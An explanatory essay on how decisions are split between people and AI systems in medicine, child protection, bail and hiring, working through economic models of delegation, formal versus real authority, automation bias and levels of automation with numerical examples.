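# Delegating judgment and delegating execution to AI in finance, medicine, hiring and war

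## What is handed over when a system recommends instead of obeys

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a computer system do part of the work that a person would otherwise do. That part can be small and mechanical, as when a payroll program transfers salaries that an employer has fixed. Other software scores loan applicants, ranks job candidates, proposes treatments or picks out military targets. Its users either see its output before deciding or let it act without them. In both cases the system does some of the deciding, though a loan officer, doctor or commander often still gives the final approval.

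Execution means carrying out an action whose goal and terms someone else has already settled. Judgment means deciding what counts as a good outcome, how much each error matters and which action to take given what is known. The principal is the person or organisation, such as a hospital, bank or army, that chooses who decides on its behalf. The expert is the human who works with the system, such as a doctor or loan officer.

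Execution can be complex without becoming judgment. In the late 1970s, MIT engineers working on underwater robot arms programmed one to take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the resistance was above a certain force, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm repeated the steps. The program chose between two branches after every turn, but the operator had set the goal, the test and the force threshold.

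### The parts of a decision

Herbert Simon's model of rational decisions has four stages, which Saylor Academy's *Using Data for Efficiency and Effectiveness* lists as intelligence (is there a problem?), design (what could one do about it?), choice (which alternative is best?) and implementation. "Choice" is too broad a category for working out who holds authority, because it combines predicting what will happen, weighing each result and making the final pick. A finer division has seven parts: setting the goal, finding options, predicting, weighing outcomes, choosing, acting, and reviewing the result. Prediction here means estimating any unknown fact, present or future, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a patient has a clot.

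In an invented case, a man of 58 comes to an emergency department with chest pain. He may have a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the wall of the aorta (the body's main artery) or acid reflux. A blood thinner helps with a heart attack or a clot but can kill him if his aorta is torn.

Suppose first that the doctor has only a calculator. She has already settled on the blood thinner, she types in the patient's weight and the dose per kilogram, and the program multiplies. If she has picked the wrong drug, she gets correct arithmetic for the wrong drug. Every part of the decision stays with her except a sliver of the acting. (A risk calculator, which turns age, heart tracing and blood test into a percentage chance of a heart attack, is a different thing despite the name, since it already predicts.)

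Suppose she now has a system that reads the record and returns a ranked list: heart attack 62 per cent, reflux 21, lung clot 9 and, further down, aortic tear 1. The system has done the predicting and some of the work of finding options, since she is less likely to look for a condition that the list omits. She still does the weighing, which here means deciding whether to send the man for a scan before giving him a drug. The scan would lose time if he is having a heart attack, but the drug would be disastrous if he has an aortic tear.

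The third system displays one line, "Start the blood thinner now." This is a recommendation, an output that names an action or a preferred option rather than a fact or an estimate. To turn probabilities into a recommendation, the system needs weights for the possible harms. Suppose that delaying treatment for a scan causes 1 unit of harm, and that giving the drug to a patient with a tear causes 200. Scanning first is then worth it whenever the chance of a tear exceeds 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent. This threshold is a cut-off, the score at which the treatment of a case changes. This patient's chance is 1 per cent, so he should have the scan. If the harm of the drug is 50 instead of 200, the threshold rises to 2 per cent, and he should get the drug at once. A doctor who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which ratio produced it. She still chooses whether to follow it or depart from it (an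 override), and she still acts and reviews.

The fourth system itself sends the order to the pharmacy and the infusion pump. It is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. If the order waits for the doctor's approval, there is a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. If it does not wait, the system works under a mandate, which is advance permission to act within stated limits without approval of each action. The doctor can then only review the order afterward, if somebody has given her the time and the records to do so.

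| Part of the decision | Calculator | Ranked list | Single recommendation | System that orders under a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Doctor | Doctor | Mostly fixed in the design | Fixed in the design and the mandate |
| Finding options | Doctor | Shared | System | System |
| Predicting | Doctor | System | System | System |
| Weighing outcomes | Doctor | Doctor | System, with weights from earlier | System, with weights from earlier |
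| Choosing | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor accepts or overrides | System |
| Acting | Doctor, with help on the sums | Doctor | Doctor | System |
| Reviewing | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor, afterwards |

### Signing and deciding

The hospital's rules may give the doctor the last word in the first three cases, and also in the fourth if orders wait for her approval. That is formal authority, the recognised right to make the final decision. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and economists have modelled how the two can diverge. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that, in research teams that mix people and AI agents, whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives reach the decision maker can shape the decision without any right to approve it. The ranked list of diagnoses influences the doctor's decision in the same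 way.

They also suggest asking separately what work a decision requires, who does it, and who may turn the result into a consequential action. Different people or systems can hold the permissions to propose, execute, approve and stop an action. In an AI research system, a "critic" agent may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to stop it. In a hospital, a pharmacist who notices a dangerous order may be able to block it, or may only be able to phone the prescriber.

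For Zheng and colleagues, an approval is more than a signature only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and the objections to the proposal, request further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Under the third system, the doctor could meet these conditions if the screen also showed her the probabilities and the second-ranked option, and if she had ten minutes. She probably could not meet them if she had only one line of text and a full waiting room.

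Even an expert who is well placed to overrule a system may fail to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other evidence should have prevailed. A doctor may give the drug because the screen recommends it, although the patient describes a tearing pain in his back, or she may never consider the aorta because no alert appeared. Parasuraman and Riley classed such over-reliance as "misuse" of automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and distinguished it from "disuse", or under-reliance. They listed workload and the automation's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Automation bias therefore depends partly on staffing and design, and a hospital cannot eliminate it just by telling doctors to be careful.

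### Prediction without judgment

The difference between the ranked list and the single recommendation rests on a distinction that three University of Toronto economists drew between prediction and judgment. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat recent advances in AI as advances in prediction, which they define as using known information to generate new information. They ask what becomes more valuable once prediction is cheap.

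Agrawal and colleagues start from the textbook account of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks an action *x*, whose payoff *u(x, θ)* depends on a state of the world *θ* that she cannot observe. A prediction gives her information about which state holds. She then takes the action with the highest average payoff, weighting each state by its probability given the prediction. Agrawal and colleagues drop the textbook assumption that *u* is known. In their model, somebody has to spend time and effort working out what each action is worth in each state, and they call this work judgment. Their sense of the word is narrower than the general one given earlier and corresponds to the weighing of outcomes.

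The main illustration is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was honest or fraudulent, the decision would be trivial. When it has only a probability, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through. Data on past fraud can't settle the first of these, which depends on how much the bank minds embarrassing a customer at a till. In a second example, a machine reports that a mass in the liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Whoever decides on a biopsy needs six more values, the payoffs of doing it and of not doing it in each of the three states. The paper leaves open whether the radiologist or someone further along the chain should supply them, which in an organisation is already a question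 about who has authority.

A small version of their model shows exactly how the two skills are related. There are two states, and the first has a probability of 70 per cent. A safe action always yields 5, and a risky one yields either 10 or 0 in each state. Before thinking about it, the decision maker gives the risky action a 40 per cent chance of yielding 10 in each state. The figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of judgment.

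| What the decision maker has | What she does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgment | Compares 4 with 5 and plays safe | 5 |
| A perfect prediction of the state | Still compares 4 with 5 and plays safe | 5 |
| Judgment: the payoffs in both states | Takes the risk whenever it pays in the likelier state | 6.28 |
| Both | Takes the risk exactly when it pays | 7 |

Perfect prediction is worth 0.72 here to someone who knows what she wants from each state, and nothing to someone who does not. Agrawal and colleagues prove that prediction and judgment are complements when judgment is not too difficult.

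The weak point in their argument is the assumption, stated openly in 2018, that only humans can do judgment because an AI had no way to work out a utility function that exists in people's heads. Yet the third chest-pain system does attach values to outcomes. A guideline committee may have written them in, or the system may have learned them from thousands of past treatment decisions without anyone stating them. Whether judgment will stay human is disputed, but a recommendation does depend on values, and the doctor at the bedside may not have supplied them.

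### A bicycle for the mind

Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, liked to call the computer a bicycle for the mind. The comparison suits a tool that amplifies what its user already intends, because a bicycle takes its rider further for the same effort but leaves the choice of route to the rider. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) turn the comparison into a model that divides the human contribution into three parts.

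Implementation skill is how effectively a person turns effort into results, such as how well a designer draws and calculates. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see what could be improved. In the model, its measure is γ, the probability that the person spots another improvement worth making. Payoff judgment is knowing which action suits a given state, and its measure is α, the probability of getting from a diagnosis to a treatment.

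Work proceeds in rounds. In each round, the person either spots an opportunity, with probability γ, or stops. If each round brings a net benefit *M*, the whole process is worth γ*M*/(1 − γ). A designer with γ of 0.5 can expect a total of *M*, and one with γ of 0.8 can expect four times *M*. If design software raises *M* by one unit for both, the first gains one unit and the second gains four. The software substitutes for drawing skill, which makes that skill less valuable and the ability to see what is wrong with a design more valuable. In the equations, the tool only raises the chance of success for a given effort and lowers the cost of effort. It counts as a bicycle because it doesn't change γ or α.

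Payoff judgment does not always complement an AI tool. In Agrawal and colleagues' medical example, a doctor puts less effort into diagnosis when she has an AI tool, because the tool has already handled the easy part, but her diagnosis still becomes more accurate. The gain is larger for a doctor with a high α. A doctor who cannot identify any treatment gains nothing from a better diagnosis, so Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give such tools first to doctors with the knowledge and authority to act on them. Payoff judgment also has a drawback, since a doctor who knows a treatment for everything will also treat wrong diagnoses. In their general model, even the gain in accuracy is uncertain, because effort may fall so far that the success rate drops. Payoff judgment and the tool then no longer complement each other.

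There is little evidence so far for the three-way division. One cited experiment comes close. Roldán-Monés (2024) gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. This is consistent with the tool replacing implementation skill and amplifying judgment, but the judges scored speeches, and treating better refutation as better judgment is an interpretation.

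Unlike a bicycle, the fourth chest-pain system runs without a person steering it. Agrawal and colleagues describe automation as judgment that someone specifies before the task begins, in rules, code or training data. They represent the loss of flexibility by multiplying each kind of judgment by a factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that an automated system spots nine-tenths as many opportunities as a person would, where the person has γ of 0.8 and discounts each later round by a tenth. The loss compounds over the rounds, so the automated system must earn about 1.4 times as much per round as the person with a tool to come out ahead. This leads to their paradox that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because they also make the person more productive. The result depends on capping the factor at 1, which excludes systems that spot more opportunities than a person does. For such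 systems, the penalty becomes a bonus. Even without the cap, automating the treatment of chest pain still moves judgment to an earlier date and to other people, who have never met the patient.

The authors have also changed their position since 2018, and now write that generative AI, which produces text and images, supplies aspects of both kinds of judgment. A system that proposes the next improvement or picks the treatment is deciding some of what gets done.

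### Scales from manual to automatic

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and gave engineers a ten-level scale for classifying machines by how much they take over. Later writers usually repeat the scale in the following form.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts |
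| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

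The scale draws some distinctions that matter a great deal in practice, such as the one between waiting for approval (level 5) and waiting for a veto (level 6). If a tired doctor does nothing, the treatment does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. But the scale measures two different things. From level 2 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the thinking but takes no action. From level 5 upwards, the computer has already made its suggestion, and the levels differ in who triggers the action and who hears about it.

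A doctor who sets an infusion pump to a drug, a rate and a limit delegates no judgment to it, even though the pump then delivers the drug all night without further approval. The ranked list of diagnoses, by contrast, shapes her view of what is wrong with the patient. Yet the pump belongs at 7 or above on the ten levels and the list at 2 or 3, so a hospital that used the levels to guard against the loss of human control would start with the pump. The usual definition of automation does not distinguish the two either. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as "the independent accomplishment of a function" that a human formerly carried out, which covers both the pump and the list.

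In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replaced the single scale of automation with four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can be automated to a low or high degree, independently of the others. The pump is highly automated in implementation and hardly at all in the other three. The list is highly automated in the first two functions, slightly in selection and not at all in implementation. Delegated analysis and delegated action can therefore be assessed separately. Shneiderman, whom Zheng and colleagues cite, went further and argued that a system can combine a high degree of automation with a high degree of human control, which is impossible on a single scale from manual to automatic.

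Experiments give some support for treating the functions separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* studied people controlling a changing process and found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. When the computer took over selecting options, the operators had less work and understood the situation better, though performance rose only slightly. The effect therefore depended on which function the computer took and whether it shared that function with the operator. How far this applies to a hospital ward is less certain. Researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they want research to move from constrained artificial tasks to real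 operating environments.

The four functions are also incomplete as an account of authority, because they describe how information moves from the sensor to the action but not where the goal came from or who set the weights. "Selecting a decision" has to cover both the doctor who clicks to accept the blood thinner and the committee that, some years earlier, set the harm of giving that drug to a patient with a torn aorta at 50 rather than 200. For this patient, the committee's choice of number determined whether the system recommended a scan or the drug.

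## Why the person with the final say may not be the one who decides

Besides fixing weights in advance, organisations limit experts by letting them choose freely only within bounds. In the late 1970s the economist Bengt Holmström modelled how wide those bounds should be. Economists still build on his model when they study whether a person or an AI should decide.

In that model, only the expert knows the facts of the case, but the expert wants something slightly different from what the principal wants. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) describe the standard version in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. The principal's ideal decision is a number between 0 and 1 that only the expert can observe, and every value is equally likely. The expert's ideal is higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and its own ideal. The principal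 cannot pay for good decisions, so it can influence the outcome only by choosing which decisions to permit.

Suppose a hospital lets a doctor decide how long patients stay. The right stay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 days, and the doctor always wants one day more than the hospital does. The hospital does best to let her choose any stay up to 9 days. The cap affects only patients who need more than 8 days. They need 9 days on average, so the cap is right for them on average. The table gives the hospital's average loss, in squared days, for three sizes of the doctor's bias.

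| Doctor's bias | Five days for everyone | Free choice | Free choice up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 (cap of 9 days) |
| 3 days | 8.3 | 9.0 | 5.4 (cap of 7 days) |
| 5 days | 8.3 | 25.0 | 8.3 (cap of 5 days) |

A doctor with a bias of three days does worse than a rule that ignores the patient if she has full discretion, but better if her choices are capped. With a bias of five days, the cap leaves her no useful discretion. A single permitted range with a limit is not always the best arrangement. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which it is, and shows that they hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

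This doctor knows from the start what each patient needs. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) study an expert who has to make an effort to find out. Discretion then also works as an incentive, because a doctor who can't act on what she learns has little reason to learn it. When her bias is small, the hospital does best to cap the length of stay and also forbid stays close to the one she would choose without examining the patient, which here is about six days. Guessing then gives her a worse result, so an examination becomes worth the effort. When examinations take a certain amount of effort, the hospital even prefers a slightly biased doctor to an unbiased one, because its own default is five days and forbidding six hurts the doctor more than it hurts the hospital.

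### Authority follows information

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how someone can have the right to decide and yet not decide. A manager and an expert look for a project among several that seem alike. The manager has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, the expert has probability *e*, and each can raise that probability by working harder. At least one project is so bad that neither would pick one without knowing what it is worth. If the manager is informed, she takes her own favourite. If only the expert is informed, he proposes his favourite. The manager could refuse, but she approves it because, on average, a project he likes is still better for her than no project.

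Suppose a manager has the final word on 100 decisions but has time to understand only 20 of them, while an expert understands 80 per cent of the rest. The manager decides 20 cases and the expert decides 64. Nothing happens in the other 16, which neither of them understands. The manager's signature is still on all 84 projects that go ahead. Overload and urgency both leave more of the decisions to the expert. Aghion and Tirole give the example of the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is written.

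A superior who cannot investigate can still set a standard in advance. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) reviews work on principals who can only accept or reject what an expert proposes. In a model by Jon and Robert Kleinberg, a principal who accepts any proposal above a preset standard can expect at least half of what she would get by seeing every option herself. This guarantee holds only if she can check the value of the proposal she receives.

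In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager can gain from being too busy to interfere, because an expert works harder when she is less likely to overrule him. Closer supervision can also leave her with less information. If their interests differ enough, the expert will withhold facts that would help her overrule him. As a middle course, the manager can let the expert start without permission but keep the power to stop the project later at a high cost. She then intervenes only when the stakes are large. An AI agent under a mandate often works on similar terms.

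A doctor who reviews a system's recommendations is in the manager's position, except that overruling software does not reduce its effort. So she gives up control by deferring to it, without gaining any extra initiative. Approving its recommendations without checking them also makes sense only if the system's aims are close to hers, and she may have no way of knowing whether they are.

### A better AI and a less diligent expert

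Software can still change how hard people work. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replace the manager's own investigation in the 1997 model with an AI. Their examples are a truck driver who wants to drive through a friend's town for lunch and a hiring manager who may want to discriminate. The same structure fits a hospital and a doctor who must choose a treatment plan.

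The hospital's favourite plan is worth *B* to the hospital and *βb* to the doctor. The doctor's favourite is worth *b* to her and *αB* to the hospital. The alignment parameters *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means a party is just as happy with the other's favourite. A blind choice could be disastrous, so if nobody learns anything, the patient gets a neutral option worth 0 to both sides. The AI finds the hospital's favourite plan with probability *E*, without reducing anyone's payoff. The doctor learns about the plans with probability *e*, and the effort reduces her payoff by *g(e)*. She knows *E* when she chooses her effort.

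If the AI has authority, its plan goes ahead whenever it finds one. The doctor's plan matters only when the AI has found nothing:

- Hospital: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*
- Doctor: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g(e)*

If the doctor has authority, she follows her own plan whenever she has one and otherwise accepts the AI's:

- Hospital: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*
- Doctor: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g(e)*

She raises her effort until a little more of it costs as much as it brings her. This gives two conditions, in which *g′(e)* is the cost of a little more effort:

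- AI authority: (1 − *E*)*b* = *g′(e)*
- Doctor's authority: (1 − *Eβ*)*b* = *g′(e)*

Both left-hand sides shrink as *E* rises, so a better AI makes the doctor work less, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel". When the AI has authority, her work is wasted whenever the AI succeeds. Her work is never wasted when she has authority, but it gains her less because the AI's plan already gives her a share *β* of what she could get. Since *β* is at most 1, she works at least as hard with the final say as without it.

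Suppose *B* and *b* equal 1, *α* and *β* equal 0.9, and the cost of effort is *e*²/2. The doctor's effort is then 1 − *E* when the AI has authority and 1 − 0.9*E* when she does.

| AI's success rate | Effort, AI authority | Hospital's payoff, AI authority | Effort, doctor's authority | Hospital's payoff, doctor's authority | Cases where a doctor with authority adopts the AI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
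| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.756 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 5.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.55 | 0.720 | 22.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.806 | 0.325 | 0.799 | 50.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.19 | 0.900 | 72.9% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.10 | 0.990 | 90.0% |

A free AI that finds the right plan half the time leaves the hospital worse off than having no AI. Under AI authority, the AI and the doctor each succeed half the time, so in a quarter of cases neither has a plan. If the doctor had kept working at full effort, the hospital's payoff would have risen to 0.95. But it is rational for her to work less, since her own payoff net of effort rises from 0.50 to 0.575, or to 0.60 if she has authority. If *E* is the AI's success rate, the hospital's payoff under AI authority is 0.9 − 0.8*E* + 0.9*E*², which stays below the 0.9 it gets without AI until *E* reaches about 89 per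 cent. Under the doctor's authority, the threshold is 90 per cent.

The last column shows real authority moving to the AI without any change in the rules. When the AI succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a doctor with the final say in every case follows her own plan in 19 per cent of cases and the AI's plan in 73 per cent. She still has the right to decide, but it is less often worth her while to use it.

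Much of the loss comes from the assumed cost function. With this quadratic cost and no AI, the doctor puts in effort 1 and never fails, so the AI is being compared with a perfect doctor. Athey and colleagues' general model rules this out by making the last bit of effort infinitely costly. If effort costs twice as much (*e*²), the hospital gets only 0.45 without AI, and any AI, however weak, improves on that. A marginal cost of −ln(1 − *e*) meets the general model's conditions. With that cost and *b* raised to 2, a weak AI still leaves the hospital worse off, but only slightly. The hospital gets 0.778 without AI and 0.774 with an AI that succeeds a quarter of the time, and it comes out ahead once the AI's success rate passes roughly 42 per cent.

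The ranking of the two kinds of authority is no more robust, because it depends on how effort responds to incentives. In the quadratic example, AI authority is always better, by *E*(1 − *α*)², which is 0.005 at a success rate of 0.5. If the marginal cost of effort is √*e* instead of *e*, effort responds more sharply to incentives, and the doctor's authority yields 0.621, compared with 0.6125 for the AI's. Athey and colleagues prove that the principal always wants a better AI if the expert's interests differ enough from the principal's, or if effort responds weakly enough. How strongly effort responds is an empirical question, and at least one experiment with recruiters has found that better AI reduced their effort.

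### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues use these conditions to derive four types of AI, which differ in who should have authority and whether the principal wants the most accurate system it can get.

| | Principal wants the best AI available | Principal prefers a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI has authority | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Expert has authority | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

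Replacement AI succeeds so often that the expert's effort hardly matters. Augmentation AI suits cases where the AI is fairly weak and the expert shares most of the principal's aims and doesn't reduce her effort much as the AI improves. In these cases, the expert keeps the final say, and every gain in the AI's accuracy helps.

With unreliable AI, the expert's interests are too far from the principal's for her to have authority, but her effort still matters when the AI fails. The principal therefore chooses a system that fails more often than it needs to, so that she stays alert. Antagonistic AI goes further. The expert has authority, and the AI sometimes proposes plans that she particularly dislikes, which she can avoid only by finding a plan of her own. Take the quadratic example with an AI that succeeds half the time, and suppose that half of its proposals are for a plan worth 0.8 to the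 hospital but only 0.1 to the doctor. Her effort rises from 0.55 to 0.75 and the hospital's payoff from 0.72 to 0.79. (It would still do better with no AI at all.)

It is hard to imagine a hospital telling patients that it had made its software less accurate to keep doctors attentive. The argument also depends on the principal having no other way to motivate people, since the model leaves out bonuses, audits and professional pride. Its more useful lesson is that buyers cannot judge from a system's accuracy alone how good decisions will be once people have adjusted to it.

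### When a compulsory human makes decisions worse

In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) asks whether a principal should let an expert act on private information he already has. Xu's opening case is the child protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. Reports that score above certain thresholds go forward automatically. For the rest, a social worker sees the score and decides.

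In an invented example of the model, 40 per cent of reports are true. The county counts missing a true report as 7 units of harm and investigating an unfounded one as 3, so it wants an investigation whenever the chance of maltreatment is above 30 per cent. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and opens one only above 50 per cent, so the two disagree when the chance is between 30 and 50 per cent. The worker also picks up warning signs on the phone that the algorithm cannot detect. These signs occur in 70 per cent of true reports and 20 per cent of unfounded ones. The algorithm sorts reports into two groups of equal size, with a 60 per cent chance of maltreatment in one and a 20 per cent chance in the other.

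| Arrangement | Average cost to the county |
|---|---|
| Social worker decides without a score | 1.20 |
| Score decides alone | 1.30 |
| Social worker sees the score and decides every case | 1.45 |
| The same, but the worker uses the county's cut-off of 30 per cent | 1.05 |

The worker and the score together do worse than either alone. Without a score, the phone call moves the worker's estimate from 40 per cent to either 70 or 20. Both figures are outside the range where he and the county disagree about whether to investigate, so he does what the county would have done with his knowledge. In the high-scoring group, a call without warning signs lowers his estimate from 60 to 36 per cent, and he drops a case the county would have investigated. In the low-scoring group, even a worrying call raises his estimate only to 47 per cent, so he never investigates, whatever he learns from the call.

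Xu proves that, in general, handing over the decision makes the principal better off only if the expert's private information can lead to either action, and the principal would agree with the action each time if it knew what he knows. In other words, the expert's possible estimates must fall on opposite sides of the disputed range. A better-informed expert can therefore do more damage than a less-informed one. In the 60 per cent group, a worker who learned almost nothing from the call would investigate every report, at a cost of 1.20. The worker in the example costs the county 1.50 there, because he learns enough to act on his own cut-off but not enough to make up for its being the wrong one. If his calls moved the estimate to 95 or 25 per cent, the cost would fall to 0.95. Anesi and Seidmann found something similar in Holmström's setting, where a principal facing a moderately biased expert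 would rather appoint an amateur who cannot tell some situations apart.

Xu shows that requiring a human decision sometimes gives worse results than acting on the prediction alone, and that having no algorithm is sometimes better than having the most accurate one, unless the two sides have the same cut-off or the expert's information can settle the matter. The best algorithm may hold back information in one direction only. Suppose that the county blurred its low scores slightly, so that the low group had a 23 per cent chance of maltreatment instead of 20. Warning signs would then raise the worker's estimate to 51 per cent, and he would investigate. If he decided the low-group cases and the county investigated every high-group case, the cost would fall to 1.06, almost as low as with a worker who shared the county's aims.

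Xu treats the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems as a duty to let the person decide every case. This is a strict reading, and others are possible. The results also show that harmful cases exist, but not how common they are. Xu suggests that such conflicts of aim may explain several disappointing trials, including one in which algorithmic advice did not make clinicians' choice of antidepressants more accurate. Experts misreading the advice could also explain these results, and the two explanations are hard to separate using these trials.

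### The cost of departing from a recommendation

Xu's social worker disagreed with the county before any algorithm was involved. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), the two sides start out wanting the same thing, and the recommendation itself makes their goals differ. For example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If she releases him against the algorithm's advice and he commits a crime, she suffers more than if the algorithm had agreed with her, because there may be an audit or a newspaper story. McLaughlin and Spiess also offer a psychological reason. People feel losses more keenly than gains, and they may measure both from whatever the algorithm proposed.

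Let *c*₁ be the loss from jailing someone who would not have reoffended and *c*₂ the loss from releasing someone who reoffends. A judge who minimises expected loss releases a defendant when the chance that he will reoffend is at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). If the algorithm has recommended jail, she adds a personal penalty *Δ* to the loss from a wrong release, and her cut-off drops to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *Δ*). With both losses at 1 and a penalty of 2, the cut-off falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. She now jails a defendant whose risk she puts at 40 per cent. She would have released him if the algorithm had recommended release, or if it had made no recommendation and her estimate had been the same.

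This differs from automation bias because the judge has noticed everything and assessed the defendant correctly, so training her to question the machine would not help. An override is worth less to her than to the court because she alone bears the consequences if it goes wrong.

How much this matters depends on what each side knows. In the paper's simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each see one number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the defendant reoffends if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If a wrong release and a wrong detention each count as a loss of 1, a judge deciding alone has an average loss of 0.25. A recommendation based on whether the algorithm's number is above one half cuts that to 0.125. A penalty of 2 for wrong releases raises it only to 0.141, so she is still much better off with the advice. But if the penalties for both errors grow without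 limit, she always follows the recommendation and ignores her own number, and her average loss returns to 0.25. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none.

The remedy in the model is to change the advice. If judges are too afraid to override a recommendation to jail, the algorithm should generally recommend jail less often than it should for judges without that fear. It can also give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain, because a judge's own knowledge is most useful in those cases. An organisation could instead reduce the extra penalty for a wrong override, for instance by auditing wrong decisions equally whether or not they followed the system. The model takes the penalty as fixed and does not compare the two approaches.

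### Informants who know the rule

The arguments so far mostly count against leaving the last word to people, but one argument for keeping them involved concerns those who supply the information. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls his first job, at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company had built a huge mathematical model to guide top management's investment decisions, and it sent Holmström, aged 23, to collect the data. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers to feed his "black box" so that their own plans would get the money. After some months he proposed giving up the project, partly because he no longer trusted the data. He built small models for single factories instead, and each time he went back to explain the reasons for the model's recommendations so that the staff could point out what it left out.

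*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives this suspicion a formal basis. An auditor scores banks from 0 to 1. Each bank knows whether its standards are high or low, wants the highest possible score, and answers a question about its standards that the auditor cannot check. Suppose a fixed rule, such as an automated system, turns the answers into scores. If one answer earned a higher score than the other, every bank would give it. The rule can therefore get different answers only by making them equally attractive, for example by offering a safe middling score for one and a gamble for the other. But a bank that is indifferent between the two answers may pick one at random, so the auditor cannot count on doing better than if it had asked nothing.

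Suppose the rule now settles a random half of the cases and a human auditor settles the other half. The rule gives 0 for the answer "low" and 1 for "high", while the auditor is free to interpret the answers and score accordingly. If banks use both answers, the two must earn the same score on average. Since the rule scores "high" a full point above "low", the auditor must score "low" a full point above "high". She will do that only if she is certain that "low" comes from the good banks and "high" from the bad ones. Her discretion therefore makes the answers fully reveal which banks are good, even though every bank says the opposite of the truth.

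In this simple example, the rule gives the wrong score every time it applies, so the information is useful only to the human. Iakovlev's best design uses a better rule for most decisions, with occasional human intervention to keep the answers informative. On this view, comparing the accuracy of human and automated decisions misses part of what the human contributes, because her presence improves the data that the automated system uses. The result depends on assuming that the banks will not all give the same answer, which Iakovlev admits no mechanism of this kind can prevent. It also requires informants who can work out how a human will interpret their answers, which is more plausible for banks than for people filling in a form.

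### What the models leave out

In the models of Aghion and Tirole and Athey and colleagues, the person and the AI each learn either everything or nothing, and an AI that has found nothing reports that. Except in the deliberately skewed systems, the AI never proposes a convincing plan that is wrong. The doctor therefore puts her effort into finding plans of her own and none into checking the AI's, although checking is the task that most rules on human oversight are meant to address. The distinction matters because closer supervision makes people behave better in models of monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as Aghion and Tirole point out.

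The models also assume that the principal knows a great deal. In Xu's model, the county knows the social worker's cut-off and how much he learns from a phone call, though Xu lists measuring such things as future work. In practice, a hospital sees only that a doctor overrode the system, and has to guess whether she knew something or just preferred her own way. Most of the models also leave out the effects of time. In Athey and colleagues' model, the doctor can return to full effort whenever the AI is switched off. A real doctor who had made her own plan in only 19 per cent of cases for several years might find that planning had become harder, or that she could no longer do it well.

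Patients, defendants and families count only as far as the principal cares about them, so a rise in the hospital's payoff from 0.72 to 0.79 doesn't necessarily mean that patients are better off.

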